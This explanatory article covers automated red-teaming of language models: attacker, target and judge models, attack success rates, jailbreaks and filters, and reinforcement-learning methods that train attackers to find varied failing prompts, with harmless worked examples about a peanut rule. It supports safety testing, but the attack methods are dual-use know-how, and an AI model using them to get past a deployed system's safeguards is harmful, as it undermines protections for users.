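# Automated dataset-level red-teaming of language models with attacker and judge models

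## What does it mean to red-team a language model with a dataset of prompts?

Red-teaming a language model means sending it inputs chosen to make it misbehave and recording what it does, to measure the model or fix it. People can do this by hand, but dataset-level red-teaming mostly automates it with language models. An attacker model writes thousands of adversarial prompts, the model under test (the target) answers them, and a judge model labels which answers count as failures. The result is a dataset of the prompts that caused failures. Developers study it to find the target's weaknesses and train the target on it to refuse such prompts. Often they also train the attacker on it so that the next round finds more prompts that cause failures.

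### Refusals, jailbreaks and access

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet and some of it abusive or dangerous. Developers then add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that safety training seems to work on the surface, because public chatbots will not produce plainly inappropriate content when a user asks for it directly.

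Safety training makes a model likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the same request made indirectly, such as inside a story, in a rare language or in a cipher. A prompt that gets past the safeguards this way is called a jailbreak.

Many developers now also put filters around the model. These are separate classifiers that check the input, the output or both and block forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters for chemical-weapons content on Anthropic's Claude models. The system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without the filters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a defence in depth that combines alignment training with blocking safeguards and monitoring. The target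 of a current test is therefore often a whole product, and a prompt has to get past every layer to succeed.

How a tester can search for such prompts depends on their access to the target model. With black-box access, the tester can only send text and read the replies, as any customer can. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) specifies that this excludes access to the target's parameters, its training process, and its logits, which are the raw scores it gives to each possible next word or word fragment. White-box access includes the parameters (the "weights"), so the tester can compute gradients. The tester can use these to estimate, for each position in the prompt, which substitution would most raise the probability of a compliant reply.

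The two kinds of access are not fully separate, because a prompt found on one model can work on another. Zou and colleagues used gradients to search for attacks on small open models, then sent the resulting text to commercial chatbots whose weights they could not see. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. Dataset-level methods mostly don't use gradients, since an attacker model needs only the target's replies and the judge's verdicts on them.

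### Attacker, target and judge

Write $A$ for the attacker, $T$ for the target and $J$ for the judge. One attempt has three steps:

$$x \sim A(x), \qquad y \sim T(y \mid x), \qquad J(x, y) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The attacker samples a prompt $x$, and the target samples a reply $y$ to that prompt. The judge returns 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it is not. "Failure" always refers to the target, so a successful prompt is one that makes the target fail. Because the target samples its replies at random, the same prompt can succeed on one try and get a refusal on the next.

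After $N$ attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average verdict:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i).$$

Attack success rate is the field's standard metric. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. As defined here, it is the share of attempts that succeed. Other researchers measure the share of requests broken, counting a request as broken if any of several prompts for it succeeds. This usually gives a higher figure for the same replies.

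Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the ASR as an estimate. Behind it lies a probability,

$$\alpha = \Pr\big[J(x,y) = 1\big] \quad \text{when } x \sim A \text{ and } y \sim T(\cdot \mid x),$$

and a larger $N$ brings the ASR closer to $\alpha$. No value of $N$ corrects a judge that gives wrong verdicts, and Wan and colleagues found that judges do disagree about identical replies.

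A harmless case makes the loop concrete. Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant for school canteens under one rule: it must never recommend peanuts. The tester gives the rule to the attacker model and asks for prompts that might lead the assistant to break it. The attacker writes 1,000. Some ask for peanut brittle outright, while others ask for satay sauce, for something to use in place of almond butter, or for a groundnut stew ("groundnut" being another name for the peanut). The assistant answers them all. The judge model, which has the same rule in front of it, reads each prompt with its reply and returns 1 wherever the assistant has recommended peanuts. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

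| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Failures | ASR per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for peanuts by name | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Asks for a dish that usually contains them | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Asks for a substitute for another nut | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Uses another name for peanuts | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The developer learns far more from the rows than from the total, because the rows show that safety training has worked for the word "peanut" but hardly at all for "groundnut". The tester keeps the 80 successful prompts, the developer trains the assistant to answer them safely, and the process repeats with the retrained assistant.

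The 8% also depends on the mix of prompts the attacker happened to write. With 400 groundnut prompts and 100 that name peanuts, the ASR would have been about 15% for the same assistant and judge. An ASR describes an attacker, a target and a judge jointly, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparisons between studies that draw their prompts from different distributions or define success differently. If the attacker is trained with ASR as the only reward, it does best by writing only groundnut prompts, which raises the ASR to 25% but leaves the satay problem out of the data.

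### Three different things to look for

Much of the literature on jailbreaks concerns single-prompt attacks. The tester fixes one forbidden request, such as a recipe for peanut brittle, and searches for some prompt $x$ that gets the assistant to answer it. The search can stop at the first success, which shows that a determined person could get that recipe but very little about how many other ways the assistant can fail.

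In dataset-level red-teaming, the tester wants to know how many kinds of failure there are and how common each one is, as in the rows of the table. One successful attack is little evidence of either, so the prompts have to cover the different categories of harm and differ from one another. The measured failure rates hold for the attacker's prompts, and they predict what customers will run into only to the extent that those prompts resemble what customers type. The number of kinds found is only a lower bound, because the test can't detect a failure that no prompt triggers.

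A universal jailbreak is one prompt, or one fixed way of rewriting prompts, that works for many requests. For the cooking assistant, it would be a preamble that makes it ignore the peanut rule whatever recipe the user asks for. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, compares it to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information, unlike a one-off toxic remark. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They single it out because a novice attempting a dangerous technical process needs help at many steps and cannot check the answers, so an occasional reply that gets past the safeguards is of little use.

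That definition is hard to meet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, no valid report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nobody got more than six answers with roughly full detail. Six out of ten would look alarming in a table of single-prompt results, but it does not count as a universal jailbreak under this definition.

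Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) use a lower threshold. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, they count a jailbreak as universal when its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one of five risk domains. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

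A dataset can have either universality or variety without the other. A tester could fill a dataset with thousands of successful prompts that all rely on one universal jailbreak, and the dataset would show only one weakness. The 80 peanut prompts show several distinct weaknesses, though perhaps none of them works beyond its own row.

### Defining failure by a list or by a rule

There are two common ways to give the judge a criterion, which *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls example-based and policy-based. An example-based test uses a fixed list of harmful requests. For each request $b$, the attacker looks for a prompt whose reply fulfils $b$, and the judge computes $J_b(x, y)$. A policy-based test uses a few written rules, each covering a class of replies. For each rule $p$, the attacker may write about anything, and the judge computes $J_p(x, y)$, which is 1 whenever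 the reply breaks $p$. Hu and colleagues take their rules from the hazard taxonomy of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The taxonomy has 14 categories, such as privacy, defamation and hate.

For the cooking assistant, an example-based test might be a list of fifty peanut recipes. The policy-based test is the sentence "never recommend peanuts".

Researchers who use the same list are at least testing the same requests, and a judge's task is easier when it checks for one specific recipe. These advantages probably help explain why lists are still used. Wan and colleagues found that the most often reused dataset in the 76 papers they examined was AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

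But a public list becomes less useful over time. Hu and colleagues point to memorisation as a problem, because if a developer trains the target on the listed requests, its refusal rate on the list rises whether or not the model has become safer. An assistant that has learned to refuse fifty requests for peanut recipes may still answer another one. Some testers keep their test items private so that they stay out of training data, as Gray Swan does with the benchmark items behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models.

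Prompt lists also become outdated, because their requests reflect the concerns of the year they were written. Zhou and colleagues note that existing benchmarks miss some of the risk categories named in AI regulation. Stored jailbreak prompts become outdated even faster. Timm and colleagues rewrote the published techniques they used instead of copying the prompts word for word, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. If a model scores well against last year's prompts, its developer may have patched it against only those prompts.

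With a policy, covering a new worry takes only one new rule, and the attacker writes fresh prompts for every run. The measurement is looser, however, because the number of successes depends on how long the attacker can keep writing, so Hu and colleagues had to fix the attempt budget before they could compare anything. The results also depend more on the judge, which must apply a general rule to replies that nobody anticipated. For example, it may have to decide whether a recipe that lists peanuts as an optional garnish counts as a recommendation, which isn't an issue with a list of fifty recipes.

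### From hired testers to attacker models

This kind of testing is modeled on red-teaming by people. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 US crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, with four levels of safety intervention, and the workers did not know which model they were talking to.

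The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The researchers also mapped all the attacks in two dimensions by similarity of meaning and labelled the clusters to see which themes succeeded. For instance, requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. A short summary of the study, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recommends that developers use such patterns to decide what to monitor and fix first. The study was already dataset-level red-teaming in its aims, with people as attackers and judges.

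It was also laborious. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, the full set comes to about $58,000 to $74,000 in pay, not counting the researchers' time. A new model would need a new round. Coverage was also uneven. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some of them, who were paid by the task, reused one template and changed a word or two each time. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code out of the models, although the models had trained partly on code. In informal testing, the researchers found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful type of attack, but the data they released had no examples of it.

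Ganguli and colleagues called fully manual red-teaming "expensive (and possibly slow) to do at scale". They pointed to earlier work that used a language model in place of human testers and found offensive replies and leaks of private training data. They planned to compare the two approaches on success and diversity.

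## How did the first systems generate and filter test prompts?

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the earlier DeepMind work that Ganguli and colleagues pointed to, used the simplest form of the loop. The attacker generates many questions, the target answers them, and the judge picks out the questions that drew harmful answers.

The judge can be anything that scores a reply, from a trained classifier to a few lines of code that check for a social security number. The questions have to be in natural language because the researchers wanted to find failures that ordinary users might run into, and gradient search often produces gibberish.

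### Four ways of writing the questions

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot built on a 280-billion-parameter language model. It had none of the safety training that current chatbots get. Its politeness came from a hand-written text, placed before every conversation, that described a respectful and polite assistant. The figures below therefore describe a much easier target than a commercial chatbot of 2026.

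The same 280-billion-parameter model was the attacker. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version that the researchers trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset, which contains conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. The judge estimated the probability that each reply was offensive, and 0.5 or more counted as a failure. On BAD, it matched the human labels 84.5% of the time.

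The simplest method was zero-shot generation, which gives the attacker no examples. The attacker simply continued whatever text it was given, so the researchers gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. They cut each output after the first question mark, threw away any output without one, and sampled until they had 500,000 different questions. Most were small talk about work, family or hobbies, but the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the 500,000 (3.7%).

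Few-shot generation adds five earlier questions to the list before the attacker continues it. The researchers drew these five at random from the zero-shot questions, with a strong preference for the ones that had worked:

$$\Pr(\text{draw } x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that the reply $y$ is offensive. A question with a score of 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.1. This method changes only the attacker's prompt, not its parameters.

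Supervised fine-tuning changes the attacker's parameters. The researchers trained the attacker on 90% of the successful zero-shot questions, which made similar questions more probable. They went through the data only once to keep the attacker's questions varied.

The last method was reinforcement learning. Training rewarded the attacker more when its question drew a more offensive reply, so it became more likely to write similar questions. A penalty kept the attacker close to the fine-tuned model it started from, and the researchers tried three penalty strengths.

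They compared equal samples from each method with the 2,598 opening questions that people had written for BAD:

| Source of questions | Offensive replies (ASR per question) | Questions that were themselves offensive | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
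| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The last column roughly measures variety as the share of three-word sequences in the questions that are distinct. Variety falls as success rises, and steeply once the penalty is loosened. In the most successful run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot tended to give offensive replies when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so training led the attacker to ask this repeatedly. This repetition is an example of mode collapse, which later methods for training attackers are designed to prevent.

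Only the zero-shot row, which looks the weakest, gives the developer an estimate of how often this chatbot misbehaves in response to ordinary conversational questions. Once the attacker has learned from its successes, the ASR mostly reflects how well the attacker has learned.

A higher success rate doesn't always mean less variety. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker and a much smaller $\tau$, few-shot generation had a success rate of 13.4%, compared with 4.3% for zero-shot generation with the same attacker, and its questions were just as varied. They were also more successful and more varied than the human-written questions. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, so part of the gain probably came from asking offensive questions.

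When the researchers measured how rude the attacker's questions were, the judge flagged far too many of the opening ones. It had been trained on BAD, where a person always speaks first and the provocations therefore always fall on odd-numbered turns, so it had learned to associate those turns with offence. The researchers put "Hello" before each question to move it to the second turn, and the share flagged fell by a factor of 3.5.

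Perez and colleagues also used the thousands of failures they found to look for causes. They sorted the successful zero-shot questions into 100 clusters by wording. Questions in one cluster asked the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences, and it tended to accept the premise. They also listed the 100 phrases most often associated with offensive replies, 37 of which never occur in BAD. One phrase led to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in the chatbot's training text, and a developer could delete it from that text.

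### The same loop with other judges

The chatbot had not been trained to refuse requests, so none of this required a jailbreak in the usual sense. The tester can look for a different kind of failure by replacing the judge, the attacker's instruction, or both.

To find leaks of training data, the researchers reused the half million questions and the model's replies, and changed only the judge. They replaced it with a text search that flagged any reply sharing 13 consecutive words with the training data. The search flagged 1,709 replies. In 821 of them, the matching passage occurs exactly once in the training data, so a text doesn't have to be repeated often for the model to memorise it.

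To test for contact details, the researchers changed the opening of the list so that the attacker wrote 100,000 questions about each type, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Pattern-matching code then searched the replies. Phone numbers turned up in 3,206 replies, and 479 of the distinct numbers were in the training data, including about 200 helplines. The chatbot sometimes gave a real number as its own. Email addresses turned up in 11,683 replies. Only one reply contained a home address, which looked made up, and the researchers concluded that the risk for home addresses was low.

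A single reply rarely proves bias against a group, so the judge measured the share of offensive replies for each group. The attacker used 31 examples to write the names of more groups, and 20 examples to write 100,000 question templates with a gap for the name. The chatbot's replies were offensive more often for majority groups, such as white men, than for Jains or Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues suspected that the hand-written text guiding the chatbot's behavior caused this difference. The generated groups also included gnomes and people who like brunch, and the researchers recommend the method only for finding candidates that a person then reviews.

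Perez and colleagues also let the attacker and the chatbot talk for up to 16 turns. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as an adversarial conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely. Tests that ask only one question can't detect either pattern. In DeepMind's summary of the work, they call the method one component alongside many others.

### Planning the topics first

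The 2022 attacker could generate prompts on any topic that its one-line opening allowed. A company about to launch a product usually has particular worries and users in mind. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), a method from Google Research, makes these explicit before the attacker writes any prompts.

The developer first picks the dimensions along which prompts should vary, and a language model lists values for each. For the canteen cooking assistant, the dimensions might be the type of dish, the form of the request and the country. The developer then prunes the lists and decides how many prompts to generate for each value. Next, the model writes prompts for combinations of values, such as stew, school newsletter and Senegal. Each prompt is already labelled with the values used to generate it, so the developer can check coverage without paying annotators.

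The demonstration used an imaginary English-language writing tool with users worldwide, and the concern was that it would give advice on dangerous or illegal activities. The dimensions were the activity (the "policy concept"), the format of the text (the "task") and the region. The model wrote prompts twice for every activity, each time with three random formats and three random regions. It also had to explain why each prompt was harmful and how it suited the region. This produced 3,269 prompts.

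Radharapu and colleagues then counted how often words from their three lists appeared in these prompts and in older datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts | Activity words per prompt | Format words per prompt | Region words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 3,269 | 0.384 | 0.148 | 0.410 |
| Method of Perez and colleagues, adapted | 3,899 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Human attacks from Ganguli and colleagues | 38,961 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
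| Human questions from BAD | 2,361 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.027 |

This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the words come from AART's own lists, the people who created the human datasets had different assignments, and the adapted 2022 instructions never mentioned regions. It also covers only the prompts, so it doesn't show whether AART's prompts make a model fail more often. It does show that a developer with a new product can't assume that an existing red-teaming dataset covers that product's risks.

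Keyword counts also miss many matches, such as a prompt that mentions Rome but not southern Europe. The researchers read 120 of the prompts, half of them chosen because they lacked the keywords, and judged 92.5% to be good. Nearly all mentioned the intended activity and region, but only 85% used the intended format sensibly.

The prompts were unbalanced despite the planning. Five regions accounted for 53.4% of all region mentions, while 13 formats appeared in only one prompt each. The list of dangerous crimes included circuses, horse racing and landfills, and the list of formats included a stray sentence in which the model introduced further examples. The researchers deliberately skipped the pruning step to show the raw output, but they call human review at that step critical for real use.

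### Decisions made before any optimisation

Both systems depend on choices made before any training or search: what to tell the attacker, what to start it from, which duplicates to remove and which prompts to keep. Later work tends to copy these choices. For example, *No Offense Taken* (2023), which rebuilt the DeepMind pipeline, reused the opening text, the question-mark rule and the value of $\tau$.

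The instruction has changed the most, because attackers now follow instructions instead of just continuing a text. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), an instruction typically sets a role, a goal, and an output format for the attacker, often with worked examples. It usually also includes a statement that no ethical limits apply.

The goal is often vague, though. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, complain that most earlier papers never state the target behaviour, so readers must infer it from the judge. If that judge is a general safety classifier, the attacker may produce only profanity, and the overall ASR won't reveal it. They therefore write out every goal and report success for each separately, as in the rows of the peanut table.

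In their system, a large model receives a goal in plain language and writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. Each instruction to the attacker combines the goal with one example and one disguise. For the cooking assistant, the goal might be "get it to recommend peanuts", the example might be a sauce for forty pupils, and the disguise might be to present the request as a scene from a play. The training set had 36,220 such instructions.

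On the goals used in training, an untrained 8-billion-parameter attacker with these instructions succeeded in 33.89% of attempts against small open models. Reinforcement learning raised this to 85%, though the successful attempts were slightly less varied. On goals held back from training, such as getting the target to write malware, the success rate rose much less, from 20.87% to 29.35%. A different kind of judge, mostly pattern-matching code, scored the held-back goals, so the two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable.

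For some goals held back from training, the attacker never succeeded, whether or not it had been trained. The large model had changed the goal while elaborating it, so the attacker was attempting something the judge wasn't checking for. A tester who saw only the zero success rate might have concluded that the target was safe. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also lets a tester give the attacker a specific goal, such as extracting private data from a particular system, and the attacker is meant to work on targets it has never seen.

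Seeds are the existing texts that an attacker starts from. In few-shot generation they are prompts that succeeded earlier, and in many jailbreak methods they are harmful requests from a published list. Some systems combine crowdsourced requests and tactics at random to make instructions for the attacker. Zymet, Luo and colleagues replace the random choice with a trained one in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. When an attacker rewrites a seed request, the result usually stays close in meaning to the original, so the seeds limit what the attacker can find.

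*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) uses no seed requests. It gives the attacker a short description of a person, such as an engineer or a dog owner, and asks for a question that person might ask. Drawing ten questions for each of 200,000 descriptions produced two million prompts. The final prompts varied more in meaning than those from five jailbreak methods, but some of that variety must come from the descriptions, which are part of the prompts.

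Of 100,000 test prompts written with a persona, 373 reached the top two scores on a seven-point scale of effectiveness, compared with 26 of 100,000 written without one. The choice of attacker also mattered. Llama 3 8B produced no high-scoring prompts, probably because of its own safety training. Safety-trained models may still work as attackers, since Padmakumar and colleagues started from one and trained it to attack.

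Perez and colleagues counted questions as duplicates only if they were identical. Their rule would keep both "Suggest a groundnut stew" and "Please suggest a groundnut stew", and it left in hundreds of questions about being invisible.

The threshold for keeping a prompt can change the ASR more than any of this. Diao and colleagues tried 50,000 prompts on six small models and scored each prompt by the number of models that failed. They then trained a "verifier" to predict this score from the prompt alone, so they didn't have to run the other prompts on all six models. The verifier is a rough filter, and its predictions that a prompt would make more than three models fail were right 68% of the time. From the two million prompts, they kept the 820 with a predicted score of 6 as a "Hard" set and the 6,342 with a score of 5 as a "Medium" set.

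The Hard prompts succeeded 81.83% of the time and the Medium prompts 77.67% on GPT-4o, which was not used in the filtering. Prompts with a score of 1 succeeded 4.73% of the time, and those with a score of 0 succeeded 0.6% of the time. Nearly 89% of the prompts in the persona test had a score of 0. Weighting the success rates by how common each score was gives an ASR of about 1.7% for the unfiltered prompts. The same attacker, target and judge can therefore produce an ASR of about 2% or 82%, depending on which prompts the tester keeps. The higher figure describes the Hard set accurately but is a very poor measure of how often GPT-4o fails.

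Free-form prompts also make it harder to define a failure. In one published case from the Medium set, a dog owner asks about alternatives to antibiotics, and the reply suggests honey and regular visits to the vet. When three people labelled 200 cases under the judge's guidelines, the judge agreed with their majority fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines missed failures and false alarms) of 0.83 out of 1. This shows that the judge applied its guidelines much as people would, but not whether the guidelines should count a reply like the one to the dog owner as a failure.

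## How is an attacker model trained to find more failures?

Training changes the attacker so that more of the prompts it writes succeed. Keeping only the most promising prompts, as Diao and colleagues did, also raises a dataset's success rate, but it does not change the attacker. The usual training method is still reinforcement learning, which Perez and colleagues used, and later methods differ mainly in how they prevent mode collapse.

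### Why the standard objective leads to repetition

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(x)$ the probability that it would have done so before training. Let $R(x)$ be the judge's average score for the target's replies to $x$. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[R(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

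The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero for an unchanged attacker and grows as the attacker favours prompts that the starting model would rarely write. Since the starting model rarely writes gibberish, the penalty also keeps the prompts readable. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} \pi_0(x')\,e^{R(x')/\beta}.$$

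In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the attacker $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

Because the reward sits in an exponent, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Suppose a cooking assistant recommends peanuts in every reply to a groundnut prompt, in 90% of replies to satay prompts, and in 50% of replies to prompts about nut substitutes. The untrained attacker writes all three kinds equally often. The formula then gives:

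| Attacker | Groundnut prompts | Satay prompts | Substitute prompts | ASR per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 80% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% | 84.3% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the attack success rate by less than three percentage points but almost eliminates the satay prompts, even though they work nine times out of ten. This is mode collapse, and in this example it is the correct solution to the problem as posed. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) used $\beta = 0.001$, at which the satay prompts' share would be about $e^{-100}$.

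In practice, training can make the attacker's prompts less varied even where the formula would preserve their variety. Two prompts with equal rewards should keep their original relative probabilities, but the algorithm learns only from prompts the attacker writes. Hong and colleagues point out that it reinforces the first few that work, and that the objective doesn't reward finding new ones.

Raising $\beta$ doesn't help much. When Hong and colleagues tried it, the prompts became more varied but less successful, because the attacker stayed close to a starting model that was bad at attacking. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly also added some variety, though far less than rewarding novelty directly.

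### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues took that idea from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, in which a program earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They added three terms to the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \lambda_E\log\pi(x) + \lambda_W B_W(x) + \lambda_M B_M(x)\Big].$$

The term with $\lambda_E$, an entropy bonus, makes the attacker more random. $B_W$ is a penalty for sharing short word sequences with earlier prompts. $B_M$ does the same for meaning. An embedding model $\phi$ turns each prompt into a vector, and prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. With $H$ for the set of all prompts written so far in training,

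$$B_M(x) = -\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(h)\big).$$

As groundnut prompts pile up in $H$, another groundnut prompt earns less, and at some point a satay prompt pays better.

The attacker was GPT-2, which has only 137 million parameters. Its targets included a model that continued film reviews and Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter assistant. On film reviews, the curiosity-trained attacker succeeded about as often as one trained without the new terms, and its prompts were more varied. On instruction-following targets such as Dolly, it also succeeded more often, probably because successful prompts are harder to find by chance there, so exploration helps more.

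For comparison, Hong and colleagues trained another attacker with a reward for variety in the target's replies. Against Dolly, it mostly repeated one crude question that drew a different offensive answer each time. A tester who wants varied prompts therefore has to reward variety in the prompts themselves.

Meta had trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, heavily to avoid toxic replies, and its own test had found none. The curiosity-trained attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the judge called toxic, but several of the published examples look like judge errors. In one, the chatbot politely explains that the user can't become a doctor because the user is a language model, and the judge gives the reply a 94% probability of being toxic.

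Sixteen people, the researchers and their colleagues, also wrote 100 prompts for Llama 2, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of how well people find failures. If the automated run was as long as the other instruction-following runs, which had 40,000 prompts each, its success rate was about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 prompts would more likely than not include no successes.

### A threshold instead of a maximum

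Average similarity to all earlier prompts is a poor measure of novelty late in training. Suppose the history $H$ holds 9,900 prompts about stews, and the attacker finds an unrelated prompt whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. If it then writes this prompt 100 times, the prompt's average similarity rises only from 0.1 to about 0.109, so the hundredth copy gets nearly as much novelty reward as the first.

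Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, identified this flaw and compared each prompt with only its $k$ nearest neighbours in the history:

$$B_{\text{near}}(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{h\in N_k(x)}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(h)\big).$$

With $k = 10$, the average similarity in the stew example reaches 1 after ten copies, and the prompt has lost its novelty.

They also questioned the pursuit of the highest possible score. A tester has little reason to prefer a reply that the judge scores at 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, since both are failures and the judge isn't that precise. Chasing the last few points narrows the search and encourages the attacker to exploit the judge's mistakes. DiveR-CT therefore maximises variety and requires only that success stay above a threshold $d$:

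$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\big] \ge d.$$

Here $D$ combines the novelty rewards with the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. A similar constraint limits gibberish. To solve the problem, the algorithm gives success a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\big]-d\Big).$$

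$\lambda$ rises while the average score is below $d$, which gives success more weight. Once the average is above $d$, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and only variety counts. With $d = 0.9$ in the cooking example, the attacker could write 50% groundnut, 40% satay and 10% substitute prompts, with an average score of 0.91, and would gain nothing from dropping the satay prompts.

Zhao and colleagues found that this produced more varied prompts than curiosity-driven training at a range of success rates, and was less prone to exploiting the judge. The adjustable weight helped especially against Llama models with stronger safety training, where the success rate of the curiosity method, with its fixed weights, fell drastically. Hong and colleagues had listed the need to tune those weights as a limitation of their method.

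### Sampling in proportion to the score

Another approach specifies how often each prompt should appear and trains the attacker to match those proportions. It uses generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a technique for sampling objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied it to attackers, with the reward

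$$G(x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log s(x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot \pi_0(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that the reply is harmful. The second factor favours natural-sounding prompts.

With $\gamma = 1$, this formula is the solution of the standard objective with the score replaced by its logarithm, so the proportions can be just as lopsided. If the three kinds of peanut prompt scored 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, their shares would be 41.7%, 37.5% and 20.8% at $\beta = 1$, but 74.1%, 25.8% and 0.1% at $\beta = 0.1$. Any advantage has to come mostly from how the attacker reaches these proportions.

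For each prompt, training reduces the loss

$$L(x) = \big(\log Z_\theta + \log\pi(x) - \log G(x)\big)^2,$$

in which $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of the sum of $G$ over all prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\pi(x) = G(x)/Z_\theta$, so writing a prompt too often costs as much as writing it too seldom. The algorithm can also compute the loss for old prompts, which lets it keep learning from stored successes after the attacker has moved on.

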